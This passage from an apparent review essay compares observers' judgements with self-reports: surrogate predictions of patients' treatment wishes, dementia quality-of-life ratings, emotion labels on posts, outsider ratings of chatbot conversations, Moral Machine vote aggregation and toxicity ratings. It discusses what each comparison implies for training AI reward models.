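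Reactions also depend on what people believe. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, reviewed models of how people reason about emotions, including how they infer an emotion's causes. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) illustrates this inference, known as *reverse appraisal*, with a present. If the recipient looks surprised and happy, the present was probably both unexpected and wanted. *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, a 2018 article by Wu and colleagues cited in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (2019), addresses the same problem.

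Let $b$ be the person's beliefs before the event, $d$ their desires, $o$ the outcome and $e$ the emotion they show. If the outcome by itself says nothing about the person's beliefs or desires, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(b, d \mid e, o) \propto P(e \mid b, d, o)\, P(b, d)$$

Suppose a care home cancels an outing and a resident looks relieved. Before seeing his face, the staff think there is a 70% chance that he wanted to go and an 80% chance that he expected the outing to happen, and they treat the two as independent. They also estimate how often he would look relieved in each case. (All the numbers are invented.)

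| What he wanted and expected | Before | Chance of relief | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to go, expected the outing | 56% | 5% | 15% |
| Wanted to go, expected a cancellation | 14% | 5% | 4% |
| Dreaded it, expected the outing | 24% | 60% | 75% |
| Dreaded it, expected a cancellation | 6% | 20% | 6% |

Each value in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of those products, 0.191. The chance that he dreaded the outing rises from 30% to about 82%. If the staff already knew that he expected a cancellation, it would rise only to 63%, because people show less relief at news they expected.

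Now suppose the staff instead see the face of his daughter, who knows what he wants. She would look relieved 60% of the time if he dreaded the outing. But because she worries that he will fall, she would also look relieved 40% of the time if he wanted to go. Her relief therefore raises the chance that he dreaded it only from 30% to 39%. Even if the staff read her expression perfectly, it mostly reflects her own worry.

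The result also depends on the column of chances, which someone has to supply. If people looked relieved when they were disappointed, the same face would support the opposite conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here as it does to ratings, and the assumption that relief usually follows the removal of something unwanted is normative.

Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, modelled reasoning in the other direction, from desires to emotions. Their program takes people's actions in a public, high-stakes dilemma and infers their beliefs and preferences. It then works out whether the outcome met their expectations and wishes, and predicts 20 emotions, including relief, guilt and envy. The program matched observers' predictions, but only when it accounted for people's concern for fairness and reputation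 as well as money. Software that infers desires from emotions would presumably make mistakes if it left out those concerns. Like Evans and colleagues, Houlihan and colleagues compared their program only with observers' judgements, which may be wrong.

### Signals from the brain

Some people show very little on their faces, so researchers have also recorded the brain's electrical responses to errors. Cui and colleagues cite *Playing games with implicit human feedback*, in which Xu and colleagues used these responses, recorded through electrodes on the scalp, as feedback. Such a signal would avoid the problem of polite or exaggerated smiles, but the software would still have to work out which event caused it and why the person cared.

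*Your mistakes are mine* (Kang, Hirsh and Chasteen, 2010), cited by Bremers and colleagues, measured observers' brain responses to another person's errors. The response depended on how far the observers saw that person as overlapping with themselves. Software that used the size of such a response to measure harm would therefore partly be measuring how close the observer felt to the person who made the mistake.

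## Comparisons of observers' judgements with self-reports

In most experiments that train machines on people's feedback, researchers do not question anyone affected, and in several the learner is an imaginary dog. Medical researchers have for decades put the same questions separately to patients and to people who know them, as in the Malmö study. More recently, AI researchers have compared observers' judgements with self-reports from people who write social media posts or talk to chatbots.

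The average difference between observers' ratings and self-reports shows whether observers tend to rate higher or lower, and by how much. It doesn't show how well the two agree on individual cases. If relatives rate half of the patients higher than the patients rate themselves and the other half lower, the average difference can be zero even though they disagree about every patient. Neither the average difference nor the level of individual agreement shows whose answers are correct.

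### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, somebody else has to decide about treatment. Most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 studies of how well surrogates know what patients would choose. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and each surrogate tried to predict the patient's answers. In one scenario, the patient has spent months in a coma after a stroke, needs a machine to breathe and is unlikely to wake up, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops.

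The studies used 151 scenarios and collected 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing yes or no at random.

But a coin toss is a low standard when most people want the same thing. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A stranger who always answered "no" to that question would be right 75% of the time. Shalowitz and colleagues found that a simple rule based on such surveys predicted patients' wishes about as accurately as surrogates did. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how much the patients' own answers varied.

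In the 16 studies, surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than relatives who had the role by law, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't, although both steps are commonly advised. Several studies found that doctors predicted even less accurately than surrogates.

Later research on dementia found a similar average accuracy but more varied results. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found 26 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. Among the studies that reported accuracy as a percentage, the median was 71%, the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%.

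The studies in their review disagree about whether talking helps surrogates predict patients' preferences. In one led by Sulmasy (1998), with 300 pairs, a detailed conversation about end-of-life care was associated with 1.89 times the odds of a correct prediction, equivalent to an accuracy of about 74% rather than 60%. But two analyses led by Moorman (2008 and 2009), each with 2,750 pairs, found no link between such conversations and fewer mistakes. In the 2008 analysis, when patients had discussed these preferences with someone, their surrogates were less often unsure but not less often wrong. If that is typical, software shouldn't treat an observer's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

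All three analyses compared families who had talked with families who hadn't, and such families may differ in other ways. In an experiment led by Volandes (2009), all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a verbal description. The experiment had only 14 pairs, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. But it suggests that a surrogate may know what the patient values and still predict wrongly because the two picture the illness differently. Lang and colleagues' theory makes the same distinction between an observer's values and beliefs about what happened.

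Observers also find it easier to know what matters to someone than how much it matters. In a study led by Whitlatch (2009) of 267 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates generally recognised which values were important to the patient but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values on the questionnaire. Software trained on the surrogates' answers might correctly learn that a patient wants to stay at home, yet give that wish too little weight relative to safety.

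These figures may overstate surrogates' accuracy. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that real decisions are made under stress and grief, when relatives may reason less clearly. The patients' answers are hypothetical too. Someone who now says they would refuse a feeding tube might feel differently when they need one, and by then they may be unable to say so.

### Asking observers for their own view or the patient's

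People choose treatments partly by how good they think life would be afterwards. In Bravo and colleagues' 2017 study of 235 patient-surrogate pairs, which Clayton and colleagues also include, surrogates predicted patients' choices less accurately when the two rated quality of life differently. Engel and colleagues reviewed quality-of-life ratings in dementia and measured how much the gap between observers' and patients' ratings depends on whether observers give their own view or answer as the patient would.

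The questionnaires use different scales, so Engel and colleagues divided each difference by the standard deviation of the scores. Patients rated their lives 0.532 standard deviations higher than observers who gave their own view did, and 0.250 higher than observers who answered as they thought the patient would. On the scale used in Malmö, where scores in one of the studies had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, these gaps would be about 2.8 and 1.3 points.

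This comparison is only weak evidence that the second instruction halves the error. Only 62 of the 635 results came from observers who answered as the patient, and 36 of those 62 used versions of DEMQOL, a questionnaire that none of the studies used with the other instruction. On the main version of DEMQOL, the gap was in the opposite direction, with observers giving an average of 94.3 and patients 92.2. Differences in opposite directions partly cancel when averaged, so 0.250 may be small even if observers' scores differed noticeably from patients' scores in each study.

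The Malmö scale doesn't show the expected pattern across studies either. The average gap was 4.30 points when observers answered as the patient and 4.18 when they gave their own view, although only three studies contributed to the first figure. The results also varied widely, and for both instructions Engel and colleagues attribute at least 95% of the variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Developers therefore can't correct every observer's rating by adding 0.532.

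Better evidence comes from the two studies in the review that used both instructions, by Bosboom and colleagues (2012) and Leontjevas and colleagues (2016). Leontjevas and colleagues used EQ-5D-3L, a general health questionnaire on which a score of 1 means full health.

| Study and questionnaire | Patients | Observers answering as the patient | Observers' own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosboom, Malmö scale | 34.7 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
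| Leontjevas, EQ-5D-3L | 0.609 | 0.555 | 0.492 |

Asking observers to give the patient's answer closed about half of the gap in both studies and left the other half. The observers therefore seem to have known that the patients saw their own lives more favourably. The half that closed is a difference of opinion about how good the patient's life is, which observers can set aside when asked.

Asking observers to answer as the patient would, instead of giving their own view, is an easy way to improve ratings, but it may improve the average rating more than the ratings of individual patients. Six studies in the review reported agreement on individual cases, using an index where 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.36 when observers answered as the patient and 0.26 when they gave their own view, and the margins of error overlap. Engel and colleagues also warn that observers may not follow the instruction.

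### Patients who cannot answer for themselves

All of these comparisons need a patient who can answer, but researchers and doctors rely on relatives mainly when the patient can't.

Roydhouse, Gutman and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy and patient reports of health-related quality of life*, studied a US survey of 6,471 people with lung or colorectal cancer. Most patients answered for themselves. For 1,011 who couldn't, someone they had nominated, usually a spouse or child, answered instead. The survey measured physical and mental health on scales with a national average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Researchers often regard a difference of 5 points on these scales as important to patients.

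The observers' answers averaged 6.7 points lower for physical health and 6.0 points lower for mental health. Earlier studies of cancer patients in which both people answered had mostly found small gaps. But here the two groups were describing *different patients*, so the gap has two parts:

$$\text{gap} = (\bar{V}_{\text{can't answer}} - \bar{V}_{\text{can answer}}) + (\bar{b}_{\text{observers}} - \bar{b}_{\text{patients}})$$

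The first bracket is the true difference in average health between patients who couldn't answer and patients who could. The second is the difference between observers' average bias and patients' average bias.

Roydhouse and colleagues tried to remove the part of the gap that came from differences between the two groups of patients. They adjusted for age, education, cancer stage, other illnesses and several other characteristics, since patients with an observer were older and more often had incurable cancer. The adjustment still left a gap of 5.8 points on both scales. This gap could come from unrecorded differences in health, from observers' bias relative to self-reports, or from any mixture of the two. If observers and patients had the same bias, the patients who couldn't answer were 5.8 points less healthy in ways that the survey didn't record, but if observers underrated everyone by 5.8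 points relative to self-reports, the two groups were equally healthy after the adjustment.

Roydhouse and colleagues suggest that the patients who couldn't answer may have been sicker. This is plausible, since their adjustment explained less than a fifth of the variation in scores and could have missed a lot of unrecorded illness. The pattern across questions also supports this explanation slightly. The gap was similar for mental and physical health, and of all the topics, physical functioning had the largest gap before adjustment (8.9 points) and pain the smallest (5.4). If observers mainly misjudged things they couldn't see, the gap should have been larger for mental than for physical health.

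A developer might find that, when both can answer, relatives rate patients 2 points lower than the patients rate themselves, and so add 2 points to every relative's rating. For the 1,011 patients in this survey, the correct adjustment could be anywhere from zero to nearly 6 points, or outside that range if the patients' own answers are biased.

The gap also changes with severity, but not always in the same direction. In Engel and colleagues' review, the gap for observers who gave their own view was 0.389 standard deviations in mild dementia, 0.736 in moderate dementia and 1.277 in severe dementia, though the last figure comes from only four results.

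*Evaluating the quality of life of cancer patients* (1999) compared patients' and observers' ratings for 90 people receiving chemotherapy in a Dutch hospital. The ratings differed by more than one point on a five-point scale in 10% of comparisons for the fittest patients, 24% for moderately impaired patients, and 10% for the most impaired. The researchers found this encouraging because people rely on observers most when patients are very ill. But only seven patients were in the most impaired group, and the researchers acknowledge that answers tend to be obvious at the ends of a short scale. If a patient can barely leave bed, everyone will choose the lowest score for fitness, whether or not they understand how the patient feels. In an earlier study of stroke patients, where the questionnaire made finer distinctions among severe problems, disagreement instead rose steadily with impairment.

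### Why the answers differ

Researchers have proposed several causes of the gap, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is projection, in which observers who don't know what someone wants assume it is what they would want themselves. How well this works depends on how alike the two people are. Suppose that 70% of people would refuse a treatment, and that spouses are no more alike than strangers. A spouse who projects would be right 58% of the time, when both would refuse (49%) or both would accept (9%). A spouse who always predicted refusal would be right 70% of the time.

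Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, looked for projection among 12 couples in England who had been together for 41 years on average. Each person decided whether to accept a burdensome treatment for a life-threatening illness as its chance of success fell from 90% to 10%. They did this once for themselves and once for their partner, then explained their reasoning in an interview. When people were uncertain about their partner's wishes, one way they coped was to choose what they would choose for themselves.

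However, when they actually chose for their partner, they accepted treatment at a chance of success about 9 percentage points lower, on average, than they required for themselves. In the interviews, they said they wanted to give their partner a better chance of living. Batteux and colleagues also cite experiments in which people predicted that someone else shared their preferences, yet still took less risk with that person's life. So a choice made *for* someone can differ from the observer's prediction of what that person wants, and software that treats the choice as a prediction will overestimate how much the person wants treatment. With twelve couples, the study can illustrate this difference but can't show how common projection is.

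Observers may also overlook how far people have adapted to an illness, which is the explanation Torisson and colleagues suggested for the gap in Malmö. Engel and colleagues cite interviews by Smith and colleagues (2020), in which people with dementia compared themselves with their peers, while carers compared them with how they used to be. For example, a man who walks to the dining room with a frame may feel fortunate because his neighbours can't walk at all, while his daughter remembers him climbing mountains. They may score his life differently even if they agree on the facts.

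This could help explain why professional carers, who mostly know the person as one patient among many, came closer to patients' ratings than family members did when both gave their own view (0.446 against 0.556 standard deviations). But no study in the review tested this explanation directly, and family members came closer when observers answered as the patient, though very few of those results came from professionals. Researchers could test the explanation by asking some carers to compare the patient with other residents and others to compare the patient with how they were in the past, then checking whether the gap changes.

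The observer's own distress is a third possible cause. Engel and colleagues cite work by Arons and colleagues (2013), among others, that links disagreement to a carer's mood and sense of burden. An exhausted daughter might rate her father's life too low because her own is bleak. But she could also be exhausted because her father is doing badly, in which case her low rating might be accurate. A correlation between burden and low ratings fits both explanations. The review couldn't assess burden because its studies reported too little about the carers.

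The remaining cause is that some states don't show. In the Dutch hospital, each patient's relative, doctor and nurse answered seven questions as they thought the patient would. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement with the patient, the average was 0.60 for daily activities and for pain, but only 0.43 for feelings and 0.37 for social activities, where doctors scored 0.20. Pain isn't visible in the way walking is, but patients may well mention it to the people looking after them, and the researchers regard questions about pain as more concrete than questions about mood.

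Relatives overrated patients' pain and doctors underrated it, so a reward model trained on their pooled answers would have been closer to the patients' own ratings than either group was. Both groups thought patients felt worse emotionally than the patients reported, an error that pooling wouldn't remove. The nurses' average ratings didn't differ significantly from the patients' on any question.

### When the patient is the odd one out

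Four people answered each question about a patient, and the Dutch researchers also looked for cases in which one of them disagreed with the rest. In 73 of 621 comparisons, one person's answer differed by more than one point from each of the other three. That person was the patient 26 times, the doctor 20 times, the relative 15 times and the nurse 12 times.

The researchers doubted some of the patients' answers. Six patients reported a high level of physical fitness although all three observers thought they could manage only moderate or very light activity, and research assistants sometimes noticed suspect responses while collecting the forms. The observers were probably right on this question, which was about the hardest activity the patient could do for two minutes. A treadmill test could check the answers.

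No such test exists for feelings. Three observers who agree with each other but disagree with a patient about her mood may share a bias, for example because she looks ill. Patients and observers agreed within one point far more often than not, so such disagreements are a small minority.

Even when the surrogate's task is by definition to predict the patient's answer, as with treatment choices, a wrong prediction can have two explanations. In a study of 707 pairs led by Chau (2010), which Clayton and colleagues include, relatives correctly predicted whether patients would want to live in a care home 79.5% of the time if the patient had no cognitive impairment, and 62.5% if the patient did. Perhaps the relatives of impaired patients knew them less well, or perhaps those patients' answers had become less stable, so that nobody could have predicted them. Researchers could find out how much of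 the difference comes from changing answers by asking the patients again a week later, but they would still not know whether a stable answer was a wise one.

### Emotions in social media posts

Software that detects emotions in text usually learns from labels that strangers supply. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared such labels with the writers' own. They collected 729 usable posts that 123 social media users in the United States had written in the past year. The users marked the emotions each of their posts expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral".

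Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race (the "in-group"), and three differed from the author on at least two of these (the "out-group"). Five language models also labelled the posts.

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Depending on the emotion, agreement with the authors ranged from 0 to 0.45 for people and models alike. The averages across emotions show what kind of mistakes they made:

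| Who labelled the posts | Share of their labels that the author had also chosen | Share of the author's labels that they found |
|---|---|---|
| In-group | 38% | 29% |
| Out-group | 36% | 24% |
| Language models | 38% | 50% |

The models did better than both groups on most emotions, although the in-group matched or beat them on grief, sadness and curiosity. But when a model named an emotion, it was no more likely to be right than a person from the in-group. It found more of the authors' emotions, apparently because it named more emotions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

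The in-group's advantage was statistically reliable but small. When Li and colleagues scored each person separately, in-group members identified 39% of the author's emotions on average and out-group members 35%. Giving the models the author's age, gender and race also made little practical difference. This is perhaps unsurprising, since people who share these traits can still feel very differently about the same event.

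People and models were good at identifying the feelings authors reported when a post contained an obvious word or phrase, such as "happy" or "thank you", but bad at it when the feeling depended on something the post left out. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki in two short sentences and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. If the author had long wanted a bird, a friend who knew this might have guessed all three, but a stranger would learn only the dove's name and species from the post.

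Writers' labels for their own posts are an imperfect standard too. Li and colleagues asked which emotions a post *expressed*, not what the writer felt while writing it. Someone who felt miserable could write a cheerful post and correctly label it "joy", and an observer who chose the same label would not have detected the misery. Some writers also gave labels that looked careless, often to posts on which the observers did worst. Li and colleagues kept these labels because nobody else can verify what a writer meant. Part of the disagreement is therefore probably due to the writers' own errors, but the study can't show how much.

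### Outsiders who read a conversation

Developers often ask outsiders to read a finished conversation and judge how well it served the user. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) tested whether outsiders agree with one another. They recruited 124 crowd workers to read 200 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. The workers took the perspective of the person looking for a film and rated 18 qualities, such as accuracy, trust and rapport. Removing careless work left 1,053 annotations, about five for each conversation.

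They estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from the conversations themselves and how much from the raters. For a single rater, the share that came from the conversations was 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, but only 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging more raters helps in a predictable way. If one rater has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ raters has

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

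With about five raters, this gives 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction and 0.41 for humanness. To reach 0.9, developers would need 21 raters per conversation for satisfaction and 66 for humanness.

The ratings of different qualities were also correlated. A conversation that scored high on satisfaction usually scored high on trust, accuracy and ease of use. Müller and colleagues interpret this as a *halo effect*, in which raters form one overall impression that affects every answer. The qualities could also be correlated in reality, because an inaccurate recommender is hard to trust. In either case, the 18 ratings contain much less than 18 separate pieces of information. A reward model trained on them could hardly learn that a user enjoyed a conversation but got bad advice from it.

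Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the people who took part in the conversations, so their results concern only agreement among outsiders.

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, collected ratings of chatbot conversations from both users and outside observers. Thirty-nine crowd workers held 314 conversations with a chatbot, half about an emotional experience of their own and half about a topic such as the piano. The researchers sometimes told the chatbot to match the user's style and sometimes to differ from it. Afterwards, users rated from 1 to 5 how much they had liked the conversation and how similar the chatbot's style was to theirs. For 96 of the conversations, three observers answered the same questions as if they were the user.

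Users who thought the chatbot's style resembled their own liked the conversation much more, with a correlation of 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for factual ones. A halo effect may have inflated these figures, since the same person gave both ratings. The outsiders' judgements of style did not correlate significantly with the users' judgements (−0.28 and 0.01) or significantly predict how much the users liked the conversation.

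One conversation suggests how users and outsiders can come to rate a chatbot differently. A user described preparing his taxes fairly formally, and the chatbot answered with "Ah" and "huh". The user gradually became more casual. He gave the chatbot 2 out of 5 for similarity, while the outsiders gave it an average of 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed the mismatch at the start and felt he had to adjust, whereas the outsiders noticed that the two styles had converged by the end. If so, both described the conversation accurately, but only the user found the adjustment a nuisance.

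Random error in the outsiders' ratings could also hide a real relationship. Their agreement with one another was below 0.25 on every question, on an index where 1 is perfect. If we treat that index as the reliability of a single rater, 0.25 would give the average of three outsiders a reliability of 0.5. Even if outsiders and users saw style the same way, the expected correlation would be at most the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. With a single-rater reliability of 0.05, the limit would be about 0.37, which is hard to detect in 50 conversations.

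The question closest to chatbot training is how much the user liked the conversation. The outsiders' guesses correlated with the users' own ratings at 0.14 for emotional conversations, which is not statistically significant, and at 0.35 for factual ones, which is. For factual conversations, the outsiders' ratings of the chatbot's consistency predicted how much users liked the conversation better (0.47) than their direct guesses did. These figures come from one small dataset, and Numaya and colleagues didn't plan the study around consistency. If the pattern holds up, developers might learn more by asking outsiders about things they can check in the text than by asking them to imagine what the user felt.

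## Surveys of people with and without a stake

The outsiders in Numaya and colleagues' study guessed how one user felt about a conversation. Some decisions about AI affect many people, such as whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash or which comments a website should remove. Researchers often study these decisions by surveying the public, and most respondents will never be in such a crash or receive such a comment.

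### Approving of a car and buying one

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about a self-driving car that must either hit pedestrians or sacrifice its passenger. In the first survey, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

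In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with someone else. Even when that person was a family member, they rated the morality of the sacrifice slightly above the midpoint of the scale. They then rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths.

The fourth survey found a similar split. Its 267 respondents divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

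Suppose a developer fits a reward model to the moral judgements and uses it to choose a car for the same people. The model gives the self-sacrificing car the higher score, so the developer builds the one they are less likely to buy. The developer's mistake is to use the moral judgements, which are evidence of the rule people want cars in general to follow, to predict which car people want for themselves. Asking people to imagine being affected would not have helped, because respondents who pictured themselves in the car still approved of the sacrifice. Their answers changed when they were asked what they would buy rather than what is right.

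Even a purely selfish person could give both answers. Suppose a crash involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and someone is equally likely to be any of the eleven. That person's chance of dying is 1 in 11 if every car sacrifices its passenger and 10 in 11 if every car protects its passenger, so the person should want other people's cars to be self-sacrificing. But a buyer's choice of car affects only the crashes in which the buyer is the passenger, and in those a self-protective car is always safer for the buyer.

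Selfishness doesn't explain everything, because a selfish person should also welcome a law that makes every car self-sacrificing. But the 376 respondents to the fifth survey gave such a law an average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario. Perhaps they pictured themselves as passengers more readily than as pedestrians. Among the 393 people in the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying the switch to cars that crash less often.

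These purchases were imaginary, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that attitudes to such a new issue may change. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also warns against drawing early conclusions from public surveys. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues instead put people in a virtual car, and one condition involved self-sacrifice. Participants generally spared as many lives as possible, but nobody's life was really at risk.

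### From a million voters to one rule

Bonnefon and colleagues continued their research with Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 crashes per session and asks which of two groups the car should sacrifice. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned these answers into a rule that a car could apply. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters. The method has four steps:

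1. Describe each outcome by 23 numbers. These record, for example, how many people of each type it involves and whether they are passengers or pedestrians.
2. For each voter, estimate a weight for each number. An outcome's score is the weighted sum.
3. Average the weights across all voters to get a single summary model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, score the available outcomes with the summary model and choose the highest.

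If $\beta$ is a voter's list of weights, the chance that the voter prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose one voter gives −1 to each death, whether of a pedestrian or a passenger, and another gives −0.5 to a pedestrian's death and −2 to a passenger's. The average weights are −0.75 for a pedestrian and −1.5 for a passenger. The summary model would sacrifice one passenger to save three pedestrians, because −1.5 is better than −2.25. The second voter would let the three pedestrians die, because −1.5 is better than −2.

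Noothigattu and colleagues prove that almost any standard voting rule, applied to the preferences in the summary model, would accept the option with the highest score. They also checked how much the averaging distorts the result. The summary model's top-scoring option matched the winner of a simulated vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten.

These figures don't show that the individual models were right. Nobody knows what all 1.3 million people would have chosen in a new dilemma, so there was no correct answer to compare with. In a test with simulated voters, the method identified the group's choice 84.3% of the time when it had 30 comparisons per voter, but the real voters had made only about 14 each. Noothigattu and colleagues intended the rule only for cases where technical ways of avoiding the dilemma have failed and the law doesn't settle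 it.

Averaging also gives minorities less influence than their share of the population would suggest. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a simplified population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. If the minority is 30% of the population and everyone answers honestly, their formulas imply that the minority gets its way in about 26% of disputed cases when the groups agree on half of all possible cases, and in about 13% when they agree on only a sixth. If the groups misreport their preferences strategically, the majority wins every dispute in any pure-strategy equilibrium.

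This matters because people with a stake are often a minority. For instance, wheelchair users might need more time to cross a road and want cars to allow for it. Even if all of them took part in the survey, the averaged rule would reflect their views less than in proportion to their numbers.

### Whether distance makes a better judge

Everyone who answered the Moral Machine survey did so as a bystander, not as a passenger in the car or a pedestrian on the crossing. This can be interpreted in two ways, each with some support.

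One interpretation is that distance removes self-interest, since passengers have a reason to favour passengers. In Bonnefon and colleagues' third survey, people rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a family member in the car with them than when they imagined being alone. If the right way to program a car doesn't depend on whose relative is inside, the lower rating reflects a bias that bystanders don't have.

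The other possibility is that people at a distance know less about what is at stake. Imagining a relative's death may have made respondents take the passenger's death seriously for the first time, in which case the lower rating was better informed. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that Moral Machine's users may be poorly informed or may not think for long, but expect averaging to cancel much of the resulting noise. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but not for ignorance that most bystanders share.

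They contrast these users with the voters in a related project at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that decides which organisations receive donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models fitted to their answers predicted roughly 90% of their choices. They understood the decisions but also had a stake in them. A volunteer who delivers the food might prefer short drives, for example, and a food pantry might want more donations for itself.

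People with a stake usually also have relevant knowledge, so comparing them with bystanders can't show whether the stake or the knowledge causes a difference in their answers. Researchers could look for people who have one without the other. Someone who has recovered from an illness, for example, knows what it was like but no longer gains from decisions about its treatment. Knowledge is the more likely explanation if former patients answer like current patients, while self-interest is more likely if they answer like people who were never ill.

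Whether impartiality or first-hand knowledge matters more probably depends on the question. Bystanders seem well placed to judge how to divide a risk among strangers, which calls for impartiality, but poorly placed to judge how bad an outcome is for the person it happens to, as the gap between carers' and patients' ratings suggests. Not knowing how bad the harm is may matter little in a choice between killing one person and killing ten, since everyone faces the same harm. But a choice between killing one person and paralysing ten depends heavily on what it is like to live with paralysis. A survey could ask paralysed people about that and ask bystanders only how to weigh one stranger against another.

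### Who finds content harmful

Judging whether a comment is harmful depends even more on knowing how it feels to receive it. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 17,280 people each rated 20 random comments from a pool of 107,620 taken from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They often disagreed about which comments were toxic. Classifiers of the time also often disagreed with the raters, and Instagram's classifier flagged only 27% of the comments that most raters considered toxic.

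Experiences such as past harassment could lead people to rate the same comment differently. Suppose people who have been harassed by strangers flag "I know where you live" while others take it as a joke. The harassed raters may recognise a threat that others miss, or they may see one where none exists. Researchers can't tell which from the ratings alone. They would need to know what happened afterwards, such as whether the sender went on to harass the recipient. Even raters who have received similar messages are observers in such a survey, because they are rating messages sent to someone else.

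DICES, a 2023 dataset, treats such disagreement as a signal for evaluating the safety of AI systems. Ali, Zhao and colleagues extended that approach in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, with 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five chatbot answers on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers all concerned gender-related topics and came from an older model without safety filtering, so the results are more informative about the raters than about current chatbots.

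Some differences between groups were large:

| Group | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% less toxic, 20.9% less stereotypically biased |
| Conservatives | Liberals | over a quarter more emotionally aware |
| Black participants | White participants | 44% more emotionally aware, 58% more sensitive |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 40.6% less helpful |

These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating an answer above a given level of toxicity, a comparable man with 18% lower odds would have a chance of about 45%.

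The results don't consistently show that people with more at stake judge more harshly. Women, who may have had more at stake than men in offensive answers about gender, found the answers more toxic. But Black participants, who might also expect to be targets of offensive content, rated the answers as more sensitive than White participants did. Ali and colleagues measured group membership, which is a poor substitute for asking people what has happened to them.

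People within a group also disagreed. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity within the gender, political and ethnic groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. Participants gave different ratings to the same answer in 85.3% of cases, but with about three raters per answer and five possible ratings, people who chose at random would differ 96% of the time.

Ali and colleagues then trained several AI models on the ratings. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on only the majority rating. Methods that represent each rater separately preserve even more of the disagreement among raters. Models trained on women's ratings also improved by 3.4 percentage points more than models trained on men's, but another AI model did the scoring, and its scores may match one group's judgments more closely.

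A model can also match the public's average while being wrong about each group within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts that 50% prefer A overall, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. If one group consisted of people who had been harassed, a developer who checked only the average would not notice that the model had misjudged their preferences.

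### Ratings without a real preference

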